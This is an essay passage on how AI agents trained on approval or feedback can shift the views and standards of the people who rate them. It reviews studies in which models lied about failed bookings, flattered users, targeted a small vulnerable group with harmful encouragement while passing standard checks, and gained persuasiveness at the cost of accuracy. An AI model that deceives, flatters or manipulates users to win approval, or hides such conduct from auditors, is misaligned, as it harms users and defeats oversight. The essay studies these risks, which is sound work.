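Online ratings allow much larger experiments. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied a news site whose users vote one another's comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or neither. An artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct an artificial downvote by voting the comment up.

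Converting these percentages into a slope would require knowing the ordinary ratings, but the asymmetry matters for an agent with a level objective. If the agent voted down its critics, other users would undo much of the damage, whereas false votes for its own posts would attract real ones.

Signs of popularity also affect whether people believe information. *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions* (2023) combines 161 estimates from 41 studies of likes and similar cues. On average, these cues made content seem more credible, but the effect was small.

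The best-known experiments on popularity used an artificial music market. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited more than 14,000 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others were split into eight groups and also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Where people could see these counts, the gap between hits and failures was wider, and the groups often had different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest were hard to predict.

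Salganik and Watts then tested the effects of false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. Once the songs had acquired real download counts, the researchers reversed the ranking, so the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs the false ranking became partly true, as songs that only seemed popular attracted more downloads. But the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The false information also weakened the connection between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

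The best songs recovered, which shows that quality can eventually outweigh a misleading count. Some of the other songs may have settled at a new level that their false popularity had made stable, and others may still have been returning slowly to their old level when the experiment ended. Quality limits an approval agent in a similar way if residents can judge the service for themselves. A listener can judge a song in a few minutes, but a resident may need years to learn whether the city has maintained its sewers.

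Early rankings also gave front-runners lasting advantages in local and national elections, whatever their politics, according to research reported in UCLA Anderson Review. The researchers attribute many of these results to a fairly small fraction of voters who want to be on the winning side. A ranking can also make the public's response jump when the lead changes hands, because first place looks the same whether the margin is ten votes or ten thousand. If voters favor whoever is first, a nearly even race may have two self-confirming forecasts, one with each candidate ahead.

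### How the slopes compare with 1

| What people saw or believed | What changed | Points of change per point |
|---|---|---|
| Published support for a policy (three policies combined) | Own support | 0.14 |
| Published support for free trade agreements | Own support | 0.23 |
| Published support for a policy, among people undecided beforehand | Own support | 0.31 |
| Carter's chance of nomination, early 1980 | Chance of preferring Carter | 0.38 |
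| Bush's chance of nomination, early 1980 | Chance of preferring Bush | 1.18 |
| Carter's chance of nomination, April 1980 | Chance of preferring Carter | 0.09 |
| Distance of a team's chance of winning from 50% | Chance of voting | −0.17 |

Only the first three rows can be compared directly with 1, because in those rows the published number and the outcome are both levels of support. All three values are well below 1. On this evidence, a published poll about a familiar policy would have one self-confirming value, and repeated forecasts would approach it quickly.

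Bartels measured the effect of a perceived chance of winning, but polls report support, so the figures for the primaries need to be converted. In Westwood and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a 55% vote share put the chance of winning at about 60%, so each point of share above 50% added roughly two points to the perceived chance. If primary voters reacted the same way, the slope for published support would be about 0.7 for Carter and 2.3 for Bush. This is a crude calculation from two very different studies, and it applies only to undecided voters, so the slope for the whole party would be lower. But it makes a slope above 1 conceivable in a close race between candidates few people know.

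Experiments may overstate the effect of a poll in ordinary life. Rothschild and Malhotra asked for people's opinions immediately after showing them the poll result, so the researchers don't know how long the change lasted. If it fades within a day, a forecast published on Monday will hardly affect the city's Friday survey. Participants in an experiment also have to look at the result, and they have little reason to distrust it. In ordinary life, many people will miss it, and others already have a good idea of what the public thinks.

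In other ways, experiments may understate the effect. They usually show people a number once, whereas a campaign may repeat it for months. They also leave out how donors, reporters and party officials react to polls, which can change what voters hear about a candidate. If several organizations publish similar forecasts, their effects may add up, as they did for the city and the newspaper.

An average slope is also a poor guide to what an optimizing agent could achieve. Rothschild and Malhotra chose policies from different areas of politics and showed the figures to everyone. An agent that tried many numbers on many groups would learn to publish on subjects like free trade and to target people who hadn't made up their minds. The response to published numbers in its own records would then look much stronger than 0.14.

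## Which version of the public should the agent satisfy?

The people in the polling experiments changed their minds about a policy or a candidate. An agent that talks to residents for months may also change the standards they judge by. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot made people judge wrongdoing more strictly or more leniently, depending on how the chatbot was instructed, and that the shift was still there two weeks later.

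Suppose residents would rate the sewer repair two out of five today and four out of five a year from now. "What the public wants" could then mean either rating. The later rating may be the wiser judgment, because residents will know by then how well the new sewer works. But if the agent has spent the year defending street closures, residents may rate the repair higher only because its messages persuaded them.

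### A model of changing standards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend a standard model called a Markov decision process. In that model an agent acts step by step. Each action leads to a new situation and earns a reward, and one fixed rule sets the rewards. In the dynamic-reward version, the reward is

*R*ᵥ(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

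where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and *v* is the version of the person who judges it. A version includes everything that affects the person's evaluations, so beliefs and moods count as well as values. The agent's actions can change *v* as well as *s*.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone after that returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob rate the AI's actions very differently.

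| Action | Natural Bob's rating | Conspiracy-theorist Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, over a horizon of *n* steps. If the AI leaves him alone, it scores 10*n*. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he gives a rating of −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100*n* − 200. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction scores 20. Over three, influence scores 100 and inaction scores 30. Influence therefore scores higher whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, although natural Bob would never want to see this material, even after he had come to believe it.

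The earlier contrast between rating and level objectives is weaker for an agent that plans ahead. As in the example, an agent that maximizes the sum of many weeks' ratings can gain by making residents easier to please, much as it could under a level objective.

Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's greater satisfaction at the end doesn't show that the AI did the right thing, because that conclusion treats a point from one version of Bob as equal to a point from another. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by rating the conspiracy theories at −10,000, but conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own ratings, and so on without end.

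Deciding whether the AI has influenced Bob requires knowing how he would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences people if it alters the probabilities of the versions they pass through over time. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences people. This includes influence that is a side effect and doesn't benefit the agent.

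The definition requires a clear meaning for "doing nothing", which is hard to specify for an agent that already runs a service. For the city's agent, it could mean sending no messages or continuing to send last year's, and residents would end up with different views in each case.

Asking residents the same question before and after the agent acts wouldn't reveal its influence either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Although nobody was trying to persuade them, people changed their answers about the same pair 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some may have reconsidered, while others were probably tired or distracted. To measure its agent's influence, the city would have to compare residents with similar people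 whom the agent had left alone.

### Whose ratings should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person does the rating. The simplest scores each moment by the person's ratings at that moment. The argument for it is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommendation systems that maximize clicks over time come close to this objective.

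The conspiracy example counts against it, and the problem doesn't depend on those particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible versions and can't change back. They prove that if the best long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive, because the loss from changing the person happens once while the gain keeps accumulating.

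Another possibility is to use people's final ratings. This favors repairing the sewer, since residents often understand a decision better once they have seen its results, but it ignores anyone's earlier objections. In Bob's case, the AI can now benefit from influencing him even over a single step, because it can turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the change at 100. Training a chatbot on judgments people make after reading its replies is similar, and can reward flattery for the same reason.

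Using the ratings people gave at the start seems safer, because the agent can't raise its score by changing their standards later. It would leave natural Bob alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, an agent that learned from residents who liked a pro-parking newsletter would keep publishing one, which would help keep their views the same. Collecting new ratings might not help, because the newsletter could already be at a stable point.

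Initial ratings can also lead an agent to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man they call Derek who wants above all to be a poet. An AI encourages him, and he becomes one but hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because, before he became a poet, he wanted a life of poetry more than he wanted to be happy.

The agent could instead use the ratings people would have given if it had never acted. Their standards could then develop without the agent gaining from any change it caused. This avoids some forms of lock-in, but it doesn't help Derek. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so the AI still pushes him toward poetry. The objective also undervalues good influence. If the agent taught a pupil to enjoy algebra, it would score the lessons by the rating she would have given had she never come to enjoy it. The agent would also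 have to estimate these ratings, since it can't observe them.

The most cautious proposal allows only changes that every version of a person accepts. A policy's expected total reward must be at least as high as that of inaction, as judged by each version the agent could bring about. Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off.

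This rule protects Bob and Derek, but it often stops the agent from acting at all. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudges, but energized Diana welcomes them and would want them even on days when she is tired. The rule gives tired Diana a veto, so the trainer does nothing. A more capable agent may be even more constrained, since each additional version it could turn someone into also gets a veto.

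| Ratings counted | Natural Bob | Derek before poetry | Tired Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| At the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | Nudge her |
| At the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| As they would have become without the agent | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| Every version must accept | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

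The only row where Bob keeps his views and Derek avoids a life he hates is the one where the agent never acts.

Diana's ratings are identical to Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only these ratings can do both. The ratings arguably leave out what matters, such as whether the AI deceived Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't directly express how people feel about being changed. A richer model might separate the two cases, but its designers would still have to decide which facts about the change were relevant.

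The three remaining objectives have similar problems. One adds up people's ratings at each moment but forbids any policy that changes how their evaluations develop, which again leaves inaction as the only choice in most of the examples. Another treats one version of the person as the right judge, such as the person when calm and well informed. Somebody has to choose that version, and satisfying it can still turn the person into someone else, as it did with Derek. The last objective counts only the next step, so it ignores later effects.

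### Short and long horizons

Looking only one step ahead would have protected natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which clickbait attracts more engagement than real news at first and then leaves users disillusioned with everything the system recommends. An agent that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because it doesn't take the later disillusionment into account, even though it gains nothing from it.

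Suppose an honest headline in the city's newsletter earns a rating of 6 each week from residents who trust it. A misleading headline earns 8, but residents then permanently lose their trust and rate honest headlines 3 and misleading ones 2. The misleading headline scores higher over one week, but over two weeks, starting with it earns at most 11, while an honest headline followed by a misleading one earns 14. An agent scored only until election day would therefore stay honest until the last week, then mislead residents just before they voted. If it instead made a new two-week plan every week, it would keep postponing the misleading headline to the second week and so stay honest throughout.

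Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives an agent time to recover what it initially loses by changing someone, as it did with Bob, and allows influence that takes many steps. A two-step horizon happens to work for both Bob and the newsletter, but a two-week horizon would be too short if residents took two weeks to notice that a headline had misled them. The right length depends on the kind of influence, and one agent may be capable of several kinds.

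### An incentive that training had hidden

An agent scored only on the present step may still act as if later steps mattered. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how the training procedure affects this in an early set of simulations, reported in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when a learner could improve its performance in some way but behaves as if it couldn't.

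In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned half a point more at the present step but lowered the next step's reward by a full point, so an agent that always cooperated would earn half a point more per step over time than one that always defected. The researchers trained the agent only on its present reward, so they expected it to defect. If it cooperated, it would be giving up reward now to create better conditions later. That is harmless in the test, but a recommender that did the same could be changing its users.

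With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations, although the reward was the same. Learners that cooperated at one step had usually cooperated at the previous step too, and the benefits of that earlier cooperation raised their scores when the procedure compared them. A different kind of learner, trained without this selection, also kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so cooperation seemed more rewarding at that step than it was.

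Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. These effects were built into the simulation, and the researchers wanted to know whether population-based training would make them stronger. This training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained this way caused more change only above about 60% accuracy.

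They tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner improved its conditions, another would get the benefit. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

These small simulations don't show how large the effect would be in a real system, but a city could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose it runs a separate agent in each district, scores each one on this week's ratings, and every month replaces the worst agents with copies of the best. The agents that remain may be the ones that have made their districts easier to please. Rotating agents between districts would be the equivalent of the researchers' remedy, but it might not work.

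Later research has complicated the case for short-sighted agents. Carroll and colleagues include the 2020 paper among works that recommend short horizons, but point to later examples in which even a one-step agent has an incentive to influence people. Other researchers have developed path-specific objectives, which give an agent no credit for reward it gains by changing people.

### When the agent changes who counts

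In the news simulation, the user base usually ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The recommender had changed the makeup of its audience as well as individual people's interests. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a whole population by treating its combined preferences as what changes. That would leave out part of the problem, because an agent can change the combined preferences without changing anyone's standards.

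Suppose 104,000 of a city's 200,000 adults, or 52%, approve of its government. If 10,000 of those who disapprove move away, approval rises to 54.7% even though nobody has changed their mind. An accurate survey would show the rise.

Politicians have used this strategy. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) named it after James Michael Curley, who served four terms as mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. His support came from the city's poor Irish residents. He spent wastefully on them and used hostile rhetoric against richer Protestants to encourage his opponents to leave. Boston stagnated, but Curley kept winning elections.

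In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a mayor taxes one group to benefit another and loses some of the money in the process. The policy helps the mayor politically if people vote strongly along group lines, the waste isn't too great, and enough of the taxed group leaves. It can make even the favored group poorer, since their wages may depend on working alongside the people who left. A long-term outlook and residents' freedom to leave both make the harmful policy more attractive to the mayor, because departures take time and each one removes an opponent. Economists often expect these two conditions to restrain a government instead.

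The mayor in the model cares only about his share of the vote. Glaeser and Shleifer note that real politicians often want a prosperous city too, which weakens the effect. An agent with a level objective is more like the mayor in the model than like a real politician.

The city could keep surveying everyone who lived there when the agent started, including people who have since left. The agent would then gain nothing by driving opponents away. But newcomers and children would never count, so the agent would serve an increasingly outdated public. This would be a form of lock-in for the whole city.

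A definition of influence based only on the combined figure would also miss changes that cancel out, as bandwagon and underdog effects can.

### When influence is the purpose

Some institutions exist partly to change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the examples of moral and civic education and public health work on smoking. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that tutoring systems and therapy chatbots are similar cases. A good tutor would have an influence incentive under their definition, so such an incentive isn't a fault in itself.

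Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to help people's values develop in ways that people endorse on reflection. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases, such as conspiracy-theorist Bob, who endorses what happened to him and might still endorse it on reflection.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that avoiding manipulation requires some account of which changes in values are legitimate. When someone's preferences change because they learned a fact, an agent could aim for what they would want if well informed. That approach doesn't help when the person's values themselves have changed, whether through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience.

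Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, propose a more practical test. They say an AI conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A change in behavior alone doesn't count as disempowerment. They also found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with a greater risk of these effects, so approval at the time can't replace the test.

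Consider three messages the city's agent might send about the sewer:

- An accurate explanation of why the repair is needed passes the test, even if it changes many minds.
- Announcing a ten-week closure when the plan is for six weeks fails, because it creates a false belief, however relieved residents are when the street reopens early.
- A month of stories presenting closed streets as a sign of competent government is harder to judge. Each story could be true. Whether residents' new attitude is authentically their own is the question the test was supposed to answer.

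Another approach is to let people challenge the agent's decisions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that stable democratic life requires recognized procedures for challenging important decisions. The city could let residents contest each of the agent's campaigns before it starts, while they still hold their original views, because fewer people may want to object once it has succeeded.

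Philosophers have a similar dispute about scientific models that influence the public. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argue that influence is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". Scientists who build a model to bring about an outcome have already decided that the outcome is desirable, and Winsberg and Harvard think they have no democratic authority to decide that. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen replies that science about people will almost always influence them, and that a prediction can do so and still be accurate. He thinks the danger is concentrated power, when a claim has far more influence than its quality deserves. In his sense, a claim's power depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and how much it matters to them.

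His main example is a 2010 finding by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that public debt above 90% of national income is associated with negative growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and his co-authors reported a spreadsheet error and several flaws in the method. By then, other economists had published results that seemed to confirm the finding and probably increased its influence.

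Van Basshuysen's argument explains why the same message is more worrying from the city's agent than from one of several newspapers. The agent reaches every household, speaks with the city's authority, and controls some of the services it describes. But he judges claims by their quality as evidence, which doesn't settle whether someone should nudge Diana or encourage Derek. Having many sources isn't enough either, as the confirming studies on debt showed. If the city and its newspapers all used agents built on the same language model, residents could hear the same mistake from each of them and take the agreement as confirmation.

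## What AI systems trained on audience response have done

The city's agent and its public form a feedback loop only if the agent adapts to what residents respond to, its messages change the residents, and the changed residents alter what the agent learns next. Separate experiments give good evidence that AI systems adapt to their audiences and that they can change people's opinions. But researchers have studied the complete loop, including retraining, only in theory and simulation.

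### Winning over simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write text that an audience would prefer. In the sales task, a model was given a product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, each chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce the winning pitch and the reasoning it had written beforehand. They did the same with campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

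Each trained model then competed against its original version on items that weren't in its training data. After training with comments, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of these contests and its campaign statements won 54.9%. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the percentage of each model's messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after the model was trained with comments.

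| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist "us versus them" rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, the product description for a watch cover didn't mention its material. Neither did the original model, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone".

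The paper's summary emphasizes relative increases, which make the changes look larger. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The summary pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the detailed results show that gain came from training without comments, which increased deception by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, although Qwen gained only half as many votes under the same training.

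Small changes can still add up if a company keeps retraining. Suppose 2% of pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the model trains on the winners and reproduces them faithfully, each round changes the share of pitches with an invented detail from *q* to *q* + 0.2*q*(1 − *q*). One round raises the share from 2% to 2.4%, which is about the size of change that El and Zou observed. Ten rounds raise it to 11% and 20 rounds to 46%. For this to happen, customers only need to like concrete details and be unable to check them.

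These experiments show a system fitting its audience. The simulated customers didn't remember earlier pitches, so the model couldn't gain by changing them.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

A year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced more extreme behavior (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users.

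In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was claiming the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

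In another setting, simulated users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This is a small version of the complete loop, because the model changed what users did and their changed ratings then trained the model. But it lasted only two turns, and the researchers had written the users' reactions into the simulation. They describe the setup as unrealistic.

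In another experiment, set in therapy, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging things like violence or substance abuse. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

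In the city, 2% would be 4,000 of the 200,000 adults. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find two with these residents and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Average approval could rise while most residents never saw anything wrong.

Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behavior when they trained the model over as many as ten turns rather than one or two. This doesn't fit neatly with Carroll and colleagues' work on influence incentives, which suggests that an agent should have more incentive to manipulate when it plans further ahead. Williams and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training and expect better methods to change it, but they have not shown this.

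### How far to trust a simulated audience

Simulated people may be easier to win over than real ones. They can't look up a product or ask a friend about a candidate. They may also favor writing that resembles their own, as El and Zou acknowledge.

El and Zou tested part of this objection by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers, so the simulation didn't exaggerate the gain in this case. But people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven studies, warns that people's ratings of how effective a message is may overstate its real effect. El and Zou also didn't repeat the test with campaign statements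 or social media posts, where disinformation rose more.

The results on harm depend more on who is in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers and voters described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by biography. The trained models still won more often. False product claims rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 6%. Training on an audience therefore doesn't always make a model more dishonest. It strengthens whatever that audience rewards, and the audience may not reward some kinds of dishonesty.

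The measurements are also somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with human ones, matching on 88 of 100 messages, but the sample included only ten negative cases for each type of harm. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, and most of the rates in the table are no higher than that.

Williams and colleagues answer the objection by saying that their result requires only a few gullible people whom the model can identify. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about the correctness of answers and computer code. Both points are fair, but they concern whether manipulation can arise, not how many of a city's residents an agent would manipulate.

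### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case with a real audience is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was the model most people used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

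OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training rewarded the model according to several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. An update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as another signal. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear from this account how much of the sycophancy came from the votes.

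Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. The trial measured users' votes, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. A model that had learned to get a thumbs-up would probably do well on these measures, so the good result was weak evidence that the training had worked as intended. A city would make the same mistake if it tested a new version of its agent by checking whether approval went up.

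OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users come to dislike, but would help less with flattery that changes what users expect from a chatbot, because their later ratings would reflect those new expectations. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

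In this episode, a deployed system adapted to its users' immediate reactions. OpenAI published no measurements of users' opinions or standards, so the episode doesn't show whether the users changed too. Any such change would have had little effect on later training, because OpenAI withdrew the model so quickly.

### Persuading real people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, directly measured changes in political opinion in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The researchers used 19 language models to try to move people toward an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

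One of the methods Hackenburg and colleagues used resembles a level objective applied to a single person. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicted how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. For two open models, this raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. The effect of the smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, rose from about 6 points to 9, and they found it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models were already more persuasive, and the method added only about 0.6 points to their effect.

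Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked nearly as well as the reward model did for the open models. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the person added only about 0.4 points. On this evidence, even if the city's agent could write to every resident individually, most of its power to persuade would come from having good arguments for everyone rather than from tailoring them.

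The more persuasive methods also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. This combination made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

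The falsehoods may not have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The researchers think models persuade people by making many claims, and make more mistakes when they try to produce so many. If they are right, checking an agent's facts would keep people from learning false things but wouldn't make the agent much less persuasive.

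About 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The effect on an approval index is still hard to estimate. Suppose 5% of the city's residents had such a conversation with the agent, and each moved by 10 points. The average resident's agreement would rise by half a point, and about 0.2 points of that would remain a month later. Participants in the experiments were paid, and few residents would spend nine minutes discussing the city government with its own chatbot. A 200-word message from GPT-4o takes less effort to read, but it moved people by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation.

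The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computation in initial training would add only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed in later training were 3.5 points apart. A developer that trained a current model to persuade might therefore get a much larger effect than the model's size alone would suggest.

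A system learned what would persuade real people and then persuaded them. The researchers didn't study what the reward model would learn from people it had already helped to persuade.

### Feeds that learn from engagement

Many people spend hours on social media feeds that learn from clicks, likes and replies. In a 2025 paper in Science, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues described an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in their feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

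The researchers chose this ranking themselves, so their result shows only that the order of a feed can change the people who read it. Germain Gauthier and colleagues studied X's own algorithm in the 2023 field experiment mentioned earlier, published in Nature in 2026. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on produced the conservative shift, but turning it off didn't reverse the shift. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

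The researchers explain this asymmetry by saying that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterward. Because the accounts people follow also influence what their feeds show them, this is the closest the field evidence comes to showing a changed audience altering the system. It does not show that the algorithm learned anything new from these users.

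The effects in both experiments were modest. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, three months with a chronological feed did not significantly change political attitudes. That experiment tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, which was also small on X, so it does not show that feeds have no influence.

### Agents that ignore their votes

An audience's votes don't affect a system unless something uses them to change it. One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had more than two million registered agents by February 2026. The agents posted, commented and voted on one another's posts.

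Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether the agents adapted to these votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups and compared the highest-scoring 30% of each group with the lowest-scoring 30%. If agents learned from votes, their next posts should have been closer in meaning to the popular ones, but on average they weren't. They got almost the same results after randomly reassigning the scores within each group, which suggests that the votes made no difference. Agents' posts also didn't become more like the posts the agents had commented on.

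Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes depends mainly on its underlying model and initial instructions. Their measure compares the average content of many posts, so it could miss small or occasional changes. Still, the result contrasts with ChatGPT, where OpenAI used the votes in training. The city's agent is more like ChatGPT because it refits its model to every reading.

An agent on Moltbook could easily get more comments by posting negative messages. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analyzed nearly 2.9 million posts and found that negative ones attracted 1.54 comments on average, compared with 0.43 for neutral ones. Agents retrained to maximize comments would probably become more negative.

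Of the replies to negative content, 30% were negative and 53% were neutral. Across the whole network, 20% of comments were negative and 54% were neutral, so replies to negative content were more often negative than comments overall and no more often neutral. I'm therefore not convinced by Ben Chaabane and colleagues, who argue from the reply figures that the network tends to neutralize negativity.

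### Models that drift apart with their users

An audience can also change because different people join it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if Democrats and Republicans preferred different AI models and each model learned from its own users. The models' political answers would diverge, which could attract users who differed even more from one model to the other.

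The human data come from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when they earned money for accurate answers. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one.

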